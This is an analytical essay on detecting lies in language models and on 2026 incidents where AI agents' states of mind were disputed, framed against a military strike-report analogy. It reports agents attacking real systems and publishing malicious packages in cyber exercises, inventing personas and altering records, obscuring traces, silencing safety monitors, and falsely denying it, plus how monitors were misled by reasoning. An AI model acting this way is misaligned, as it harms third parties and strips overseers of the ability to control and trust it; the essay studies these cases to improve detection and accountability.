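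They tried the Apollo probe and two other methods on these models. In one, they asked the model "Did you lie?" after its answer and applied a probe to the activations behind its yes or no. In the other, they asked it 50 unrelated questions and looked for a pattern in how strongly it favoured yes or no.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained liars |
|---|---|---|
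| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

On the models trained to lie, the Apollo probe still had an AUC of 0.75, so it ranked a random lie above a random honest answer three times out of four. But its threshold had been set on ordinary text and was wrong for these models. An investigator who reused that threshold from the original tests would have learned almost nothing from the probe.

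The model that reads reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained liars, but the comparison favours it because the researchers had selected for beliefs that show up in the reasoning. This bias is hard to avoid because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection, so every test consists of lies that some method could catch. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may help alongside other tools.

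### A model that is merely wrong

Most of these experiments compare lies with honest answers that are also correct. An investigator of false strike reports has to distinguish concealment from honest mistakes when every report is wrong. A probe that reacts to errors, or to the accompanying uncertainty, could flag both. The most useful control is therefore a model that gives the same false answer but lacks the correct information.

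*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) built this control from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. One copy learned to answer simple questions correctly, but to give wrong answers whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt, even though it had learned the correct ones. Another copy, which Nyoma calls the naive liar, learned only the wrong answers.

Nyoma compared them using a measure called residual rank. For each layer, the activations form a table with one row per token. A standard calculation breaks this table down into independent patterns and gives the strength σ of each, from strongest to weakest. Residual rank is the share of the total strength left after the eight strongest patterns:

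RR = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

For a simpler example, suppose a table contains only two patterns, and the residual is the share of total strength outside the strongest one instead of the strongest eight. If the strengths are 9 and 1, the residual is 0.1. If they are 6 and 4, it is 0.4, because the strength is split more evenly. Nyoma proposes that a model that encodes one answer and gives another has to hold competing information, which should raise the residual.

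| Average residual rank | Honest answer | Wrong answer, truth known | Wrong answer, truth never taught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.076 | 0.165 | 0.077 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.082 | 0.178 | 0.078 |

The model that had learned the truth scored more than twice as high as the naive liar, although both gave the same wrong answers. If this result holds up, it is close to what an investigator needs to tell version E from version A.

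However, the trigger itself could be a simpler explanation for the difference. Only the knowing liar's prompt contained it, and extra text raises residual rank by itself. A ten-token prompt can have at most two patterns left after the first eight, while a thirteen-token prompt can have five. The honest model and the naive liar, whose prompts lacked the trigger, scored almost the same, as one would expect if the trigger produced the whole difference. A fairer comparison would add the same trigger to the naive liar's prompt. The naive liar also probably had some access to the truth, since GPT-2's earlier training included a great deal of text about the world.

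Nyoma did match prompt lengths in a later test on a larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, by adding filler to the honest prompts. Lies still scored higher than correct answers for all 20 facts. But the test didn't compare lies with honest mistakes, so it doesn't show whether the measure can distinguish the two.

Other experiments come closer to version A. Nyoma instructed ordinary models to lie in a role-play and compared these lies with wrong answers the models gave without such an instruction. On Phi-3-mini, the average residual rank was 0.300 for lies, 0.198 for genuine errors and 0.117 for honest correct answers, and the scores for lies did not overlap with those for either of the other groups. On the smallest model, genuine errors also raised the score, so the measure partly reflected uncertainty. The role-play instructions were again longer than the plain questions.

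The headline claim of 100 per cent accuracy means that, given an honest and a dishonest answer to the same question, the measure always picked out the dishonest one. But an investigator usually has only one report and doesn't know whether it is dishonest. *Rift* has a single author, and it covers models of up to 7 billion parameters that lied on instruction or to win a game they had been told to play.

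*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) gives another reason for doubt. Zolfaghari trained one version of each of five models on correct answers and another on plausible wrong ones, and did not claim that the second version knew the truth. Probes could still tell the two versions apart almost perfectly, with AUCs above 0.9997. Training on any content also left a strong trace, largely separate from the trace of the wrong answers. When she reworded the questions, the probes' performance fell nearly to chance.

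A probe can therefore score almost perfectly even if the agent did not lie. If engineers train the probe on one agent they have taught to misreport and another they haven't, it may detect only which training the agent had, rather than what the agent knew when it wrote "no".

### What a flag is worth

When concealment is rare, most of the reports that even a good detector flags may not be concealment. Suppose an investigator has 1,000 false reports, of which 50 are concealment. The detector correctly flags 90 per cent of those 50, or 45 reports, and mistakenly flags 10 per cent of the other 950, or 95 reports. Only 45 of the 140 flagged reports, about 32 per cent, are concealment.

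In general, if c is the share of concealment, t the share of concealed cases that the detector catches, and f the share of other cases that it flags, then

chance of concealment given a flag = ct / (ct + (1 − c)f).

| Concealment among false reports | Concealed cases flagged | Other cases flagged | Flagged reports that are concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 10% | 32% |
| 30% | 90% | 10% | 79% |
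| 5% | 73% | 1% | 79% |
| 5% | 40% | 10% | 17% |
| 5% | 90% | 60% | 7% |

The third row uses the corrected figures for the Apollo probe. The result looks encouraging, but the 1 per cent false-alarm rate was measured on ordinary answers, while the formula requires the rate among false reports that are not concealment. The two rates may differ. If the probe also reacts to honest errors, the true position might be closer to the last row. The fourth row describes a detector with a balanced accuracy of 0.65, which the best of the three methods achieved on trained liars.

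The flag is still useful for deciding which cases to examine first. By reading the 140 flagged reports instead of all 1,000, the unit's investigators would find 45 of the 50 concealed cases. They could then rerun the flagged cases with the commander already informed, or with no penalty for a "yes".

About two out of three flagged reports would not involve concealment, so a flag cannot support a finding of guilt against anyone, including an officer accused of knowing that his agent hid things. For 95 per cent of flags to be correct while the detector still catches the same share of concealment, it could flag no more than about one in 400 of the reports that don't involve concealment.

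A second detector helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first detector's, a second flag would raise the chance of concealment from 32 to 81 per cent. But a probe and a model that reads the reasoning might both flag the same role-play, and then the second flag would add little.

The figures also apply only to reports already known to be false. If the unit ran the detector on every report, and one in 1,000 was concealment, fewer than 1 per cent of the flags would be right.

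### Which states of mind have internal evidence

The detectors described here look for a statement that contradicts what the model believes, so they test for the knowledge in version E but not the purpose. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) notes that some probes presented as deception detectors are really lie detectors, judging by their training data. A lie detector would not be expected to flag a true but misleading statement, and it might flag a falsehood that the agent typed on instruction, with no aim of its own.

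On the functional account, evidence of knowledge must also show that the agent used the information about the clinic, not just that its activations contained it. The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, whose work Williams and colleagues discuss, set the same condition for a model's beliefs. Researchers can test for use by changing the activations and watching the output. When Nyoma added the pattern associated with lying to the activations for honest answers, the model produced confused text instead of a plausible lie in all eight trials. Subtracting the pattern when the model lied never restored the truth. Zolfaghari's attempt also gave no reliable evidence that her pattern influenced the answers, so although a probe could read the pattern in each study, neither study showed that the model used it.

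In Version B, a probe might correctly show that the agent represented the building as a clinic when it wrote "no", and an investigator could easily mistake this for proof of concealment. To test for concealment, the probe would have to detect whether the agent also represented the "no" as false.

The most relevant internal evidence for recklessness is the confidence signal that Kumaran and colleagues altered, which passes the test of use. It could help show that the agent in version C was aware of a risk, but not that the risk was unjustifiable. Vilares and colleagues came closer to the legal category by comparing recklessness directly with knowledge, and a similar experiment would be easy to run on a model. An agent could receive files that make a clinic certain in some cases and 20 per cent likely in others, with the same false entry in both.

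Detecting willful blindness would need a more carefully designed experiment, because it combines a strong suspicion with a particular reason for not looking. Probes trained on lies cannot be expected to detect it, since an agent that skips a query may not have said anything false yet. Engineers could instead compare two groups of runs in which the agent strongly suspects that a clinic is present but skips the query that would check. In one group it skips the query to save time, and in the other because the answer would halt the mission. To sort the runs, engineers would first have to make the query take no time and see which agents still avoided it.

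## Incidents of 2026 in which the agent's state of mind was disputed

In most of the experiments on lying, researchers had told or trained a model to say something false, so they knew what they were looking for. In 2026, developers and investigators also had to explain agent actions that nobody had planned. In four cases, none of them military, they were unsure or disagreed about what the agent had known or wanted. Two happened in hacking tests, one during programming work inside OpenAI, and one while agents were apparently collecting public statistics.

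### Real companies in a simulated exercise

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, which involve breaking into a machine to retrieve a hidden piece of information. Their prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but did not specify which systems they could attack. The models did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that had built the exercises.

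Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company was real, but this never led it to stop. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. Early in the run it had reasoned that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the date as 2026, and never reconsidered. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application, believing it was part of the exercise, and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

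At first Anthropic explained this mainly as a mistake of fact. It wrote that the models had come to believe, "arguably reasonably", that real systems were simulated. It considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a failure to make models behave as their developers intend. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* of 31 August added "motivated reasoning" to the causes.

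On 9 September Anthropic published a fuller assessment and withdrew its July claim about what the models had believed, because it had based that claim solely on what the models wrote. The company now found biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify its actions, and recklessness, which the company defines as persisting with a task even when this could lead to harm. It also reported a fourth incident, from January, which it has not yet examined as closely.

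Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most. Researchers reran the model from several points in the transcript, with clearer evidence that the environment was real. It acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

They also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, an analysis of the assessment, the copies judged that 79 per cent of these results came from real systems. During the incident, the model recognised the evidence as real in 1 per cent of its actions. This comparison probably overstates the bias, because the copies saw the results without the preceding text, which included the assurance that there was no internet access. A human employee whose manager had told him that an exercise was sealed off would also discount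 signs that it wasn't. A fairer comparison would give the copies the same assurance but leave out the hours of work that followed it.

Mythos 5 gave inconsistent answers when Anthropic questioned it about possible harm, and it admitted more when told that no outside observer would see its answers. The model may therefore have understood more than it wrote in its reasoning, and its activations provided weak evidence of this.

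Under the *Model Penal Code*, recklessness fits this evidence best. Mythos 5 had identified the risk itself, and several times when it saw signs that it was on the real internet, it noted that its next step would work either way. An agent that went ahead only because it believed it was in a simulation should have become more hesitant as that belief became harder to hold. But Mythos 5 stopped when the evidence was unambiguous, which counts against the idea that it had known all along and makes it closer to David Luban's "ostrich" than to his "fox".

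Willful blindness fits worse, because it requires avoiding the evidence, and Mythos 5 read it and explained it away. If this produced a sincere belief, the Code's high-probability rule would not apply either, since it exempts anyone who actually believes the fact does not exist. Someone who argues himself into a convenient belief can therefore escape both doctrines, even when his reasoning is poor. Recklessness would still apply if some awareness of the risk remained, and negligence if it didn't.

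Opus 4.7 knew that the company was real but mistakenly assumed that the exercise allowed it to attack. Anthropic calls this reckless, but under the Code it looks more like negligence, because Opus 4.7 almost never questioned its assumption and so may not have been aware of any risk that it lacked permission. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. This suggests that its mistake about permission was genuine, similar to the one in version B of the strike report.

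The research model's conduct looks like an honest mistake that it corrected as soon as it recognised it. But when Anthropic reran the transcript, the model continued the attack in most of the reruns, so its stopping may have been luck, and a single run in which an agent stops is weak evidence that it would usually stop.

Tests of newer models have not resolved the question of belief. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models acted only after stating that the environment was simulated. Those statements were true, so nobody can tell from these runs whether the models would have said the same about the real internet. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently, with access to transcripts and to Anthropic's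 staff.

### An altered record and an invented witness

That same month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models in 122 runs of hacking exercises. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It had not told them to leave real people alone, because it thought models with safety training wouldn't need the instruction.

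In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented people who pressed the project's maintainer to approve the code, and when someone objected in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, which draws on AISI's technical report, adds that the agent claimed to have left the malicious code in by mistake and had one of its invented people vouch for this.

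The agent's cover story therefore claimed honest error. An investigator who saw only the public exchange might have accepted it, since programmers do leave things behind by accident.

Nobody told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI thinks the deception emerged because it helped with the task. But AISI cannot say when the agent understood it was acting in the real world, or how far it thought it was in a fictional test. AISI describes its analysis so far as "a mixed picture".

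The evidence that the agent meant to mislead someone is unusually direct. Willison (2026), a software developer, reproduces an example from the technical report in which, according to a summary of the agent's reasoning, an invented reviewer's comment should read as independent. A misunderstanding cannot explain that. It is still unclear whether the agent thought a real person would read the comment. Human attackers deceive people and hide what they have done, so an agent that believed it was playing an attacker in a simulation could have done the same without intending to deceive anyone real.

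In the example Willison reproduces, the agent also seems to have made an ordinary mistake in thinking the software project was connected to its exercise. An agent can be wrong about its target and still deliberately mislead people about what it is doing there, so an investigator who finds the mistake should still look for deception.

Unclear instructions account for only part of what happened. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise within the permitted limits. But AISI found similar behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the exercise as intended.

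Outside experts disagree about how much the agent's state of mind matters. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks talk of agents "going rogue" can obscure the human decisions behind the incident. Willison also finds the attacks unsurprising, given the open internet access and missing filters. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research takes the agents' choices more seriously, because agents from several developers have repeatedly used methods their operators had not authorised.

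Mitchell's argument explains the attack well but explains the altered record less completely, unless covering up counts as part of hacking, as it does for many human attackers. Hobbhahn's argument does not establish that the agent knew the maintainer was real. An agent can habitually exceed its instructions because it assumes every environment is a test.

Rerunning the agent from the moment of the public objection could help decide between these readings. One version would make clear to the agent that the maintainer was a real volunteer, and another that he was a scripted character. If the agent altered its record only for the scripted character, it was probably playing a part. If it altered the record in both versions, its belief about the maintainer made no difference, and the case for concealment would be much stronger. As is usual with such tests, the agent may notice that the rerun is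 a simulation.

Asking the agent would be less useful. In separate work on cheating in its cyber tests, AISI found that models did not reliably report cheating when asked and often did not reason about it in their chains of thought.

Anthropic, by contrast, found no attempt to conceal evidence in its own four incidents, although Mythos 5 had caused the worst of them. That may be because nobody challenged Mythos 5 during Anthropic's exercise, and an agent that never has to explain its actions can seem honest even if it would conceal evidence when challenged.

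### Missing traces without the reasoning behind them

On 1 October the digital forensics firm Asymmetric Security published a report on OpenAI agents that had visited dozens of government and other public websites between March and September. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI’s runaway agents covered their tracks while targeting govt websites* (2026), the agents' original tasks seem to have been harmless research, such as finding Australian health statistics and trade figures, possibly as part of an evaluation. They then looked for ways around the limits on their web access. Some of the outside services they used left records that other people could not see or that soon disappeared.

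Nobody has published an account by the agents themselves, so there is no denial or excuse to examine. The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says* reports that Asymmetric could not determine whether the agents had obscured their traces deliberately. In Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites*, Asymmetric's co-founder Pippa Thompson says only that deliberate concealment is possible. The other explanation is that the agents wanted the data, had few ways to get it, and used services that happened to leave no public record.

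An engineer could test whether an agent was hiding something by offering it two equally quick ways to get the same data, only one of which leaves a record others can read. An agent that only wants the data should be about equally likely to use either, while one that wants to avoid discovery should prefer the one that leaves no record.

OpenAI told AFP that most of the activity reviewed so far involved routine research tasks. That describes what the agents had set out to do, but not why their records disappeared. In late August, OpenAI had acknowledged that its models had sometimes tried, without success, to erase or change their own activity logs during internal tests. Those attempts make deliberate concealment more plausible in general, but they are not evidence about these runs.

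Asymmetric's investigation took only 48 hours, and the firm lacked the most useful records. Antena 3's *Au acționat ca niște hackeri umani*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Zainab Ali Majid, another co-founder, said OpenAI has the main access to its agents' reasoning. An investigator who had that reasoning might find a plan to avoid discovery, or a complaint that every other route had failed. Without it, there is too little evidence to place the agents in any of the law's categories.

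### Two OpenAI agents that weakened their monitoring

On 20 October OpenAI reported that two agents doing routine work had weakened the software that watches for agents acting against people's wishes. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes both cases in detail.

On 3 October, a researcher asked an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol to build test tasks from employee feedback on Slack, and told it not to post anything there during the search. A monitor then stalled. The agent at first concluded that the ban on messages did not cover automatic safety alerts, and its subagent agreed and warned against silencing them. The agent then changed course and had the subagent stop the alerts from reaching anyone. Afterwards it told the researcher only that no messages had gone out.

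The other case came to light on 6 October. A user had asked an agent running on GPT-6 Astra to copy part of a program from a reference version, and another agent had told it never to disable the monitor. When the Astra agent delegated the work to a subagent, it softened this instruction to keeping the monitoring "as appropriate" to the reference. Both agents took the softer wording as permission to drop the monitor. The Astra agent reported that the work was finished without mentioning the monitor. When the user asked whether it had removed the monitor, it said it had not.

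Both agents considered whether to keep the monitoring before they weakened it, so neither act was an oversight. The dispute is about why they settled on the wrong reading of their instructions. OpenAI says it does not yet have a "satisfying explanation" and leaves open whether the cause was "benign overpersistence" (quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI agents turned off their own guardrails*) or a tendency to evade this kind of monitoring in particular. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes the benign possibility as overzealous instruction-following.

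If the Sol agent sincerely thought "no messages" included safety alerts, it made an honest mistake about a rule. This is harder to accept because the agent had earlier reached the correct reading itself, and its subagent had confirmed it. Unless something then changed its mind, it knew it might be breaking a rule, which points to recklessness. It could have asked the researcher what the instruction meant. If it thought it was probably wrong and didn't ask because the answer would have held up the work, its conduct would be close to willful blindness.

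The Astra agent's excuse is even weaker because it had written the permissive wording itself. An agent that softens an instruction and then relies on the softened version is much like Pentalpha, which kept the key fact from its own lawyer. But the Astra agent may not have planned this, since agents constantly summarise instructions for one another and lose details when they do.

OpenAI plans to investigate with paired tests, reruns from the same point and probes of the models' activations. One useful pair would give agents the same ambiguous instruction in two programs, one with a safety monitor and the other with a different component that obstructs the task. If agents drop both equally often, they probably prioritize finishing the task too highly, but if they drop the monitor more often, the tendency is specific to monitoring. OpenAI has seen several other cases in which agents launched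 software without monitoring, but either explanation could fit them.

Even if the Astra agent honestly believed that it could remove the monitor, that belief does not explain why it falsely denied having done so when asked directly. If it knew the denial was false and wanted the user to believe it, this was knowing concealment, and the closest of these cases to version E.

The denial could have been a mistake in at least two ways. The subagent had done the work, so the main agent may not have had a record of the change in its context when it answered, although it had apparently accepted the plan. Or it may have thought that following a reference version without a monitor did not count as removing one. To test these possibilities, engineers could restore the main agent's context from that moment and ask a copy to list what the new version lacked. If the copy named the monitor, the information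 was available, and the engineers could then check whether a copy would still deny the removal if the user had already seen the change.

An agent that thinks it has permission has little reason to hide what it did, so the false denial is also some evidence that the removal wasn't an innocent misreading. This evidence is weak, because the agent had already reported the work as finished and may have kept to that account.

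The Sol agent's statement was literally true but left the researcher with the wrong impression, as Samuel Bronston's answer about his company's Swiss account did with his questioner. Unlike Bronston's questioner, though, the researcher had not asked about the subject left out, which here was the alerts. The omission was concealment only if the agent meant to keep the researcher unaware of the alerts, and that cannot be determined from its statement alone.

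As of 22 October, OpenAI had not yet run its planned tests, but it had already changed its controls without waiting for an explanation. An automatic reviewer now has specific instructions to block attempts to disable the monitoring.

### How far the cases resemble a strike report

None of these agents filled in a legal form, and only the Astra agent is known to have given the person it was working for a false answer to a direct question. For each disputed act, the table gives the closest version of the strike report.

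| Disputed act | Closest version | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 attacks a company it knows is real | B, armed guard | The mistake concerned permission, not a rule of war |
| Mythos 5 publishes a malicious package | C, 20 per cent | It argued the risk away instead of leaving it out |
| Mythos 5 alters its record when challenged | E, hidden clinic | It may have thought the reader was fictional |
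| OpenAI agents leave few traces | None yet | Nobody outside OpenAI has seen enough of the reasoning |
| The Sol agent silences safety alerts | B or C | It had already reached the correct reading |
| The Astra agent denies removing the monitor | E, hidden clinic | A subagent had carried out the removal |

The biggest difference is that a targeting cell would tell its agent that the strike is real, whereas Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation and AISI set its agents an artificial exercise. This would weaken the best excuse available to Mythos 5 but not eliminate it, because military units also train, often with the same software and forms that they use in operations. An agent that has completed hundreds of practice reports might treat a real one as practice. A unit could make that excuse much harder to sustain by marking every report as an exercise or an operation in a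 field that the agent cannot change.

The frequencies in these incidents are also no basis for predicting how often a strike agent would falsely write "no". Anthropic and AISI had switched off safeguards and asked the agents to attack something, and AISI's 10 runs out of 122 came from only two exercises. OpenAI has not published how many similar jobs its agents completed without touching the monitor.

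An agent in a targeting cell could easily weaken its instruction the way the Astra agent did. A commander might order an agent to report any sign of a protected site, and the agent might tell its subagent to report protected sites "where relevant". The subagent could then leave out a clinic in good faith. Investigators should compare the instruction at each step, because the agent that reported no protected site may never have seen the commander's order.

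According to noze, one of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when it read the model's chain of thought, because that reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Without the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent. If a unit had a second model check its strike agent's reasoning, a confident statement that the building was a depot could mislead the checker in the same way. The unit should therefore also have a checker compare the report with the site files and sensor data without seeing the agent's reasoning.

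A military investigator may have no more access than Asymmetric had. If a contractor runs the model and keeps the reasoning logs, the unit might have only the report and a list of database queries. It would depend on the contractor to explain its own product, and the contractor's first explanation could be wrong. Anthropic had the complete transcripts and still took about six weeks to withdraw its account of what its models had believed. A commander who receives credible information about a destroyed clinic cannot wait that long to report it. The duty to report does not depend on the agent's state of mind, so the commander does not need to settle that question first.
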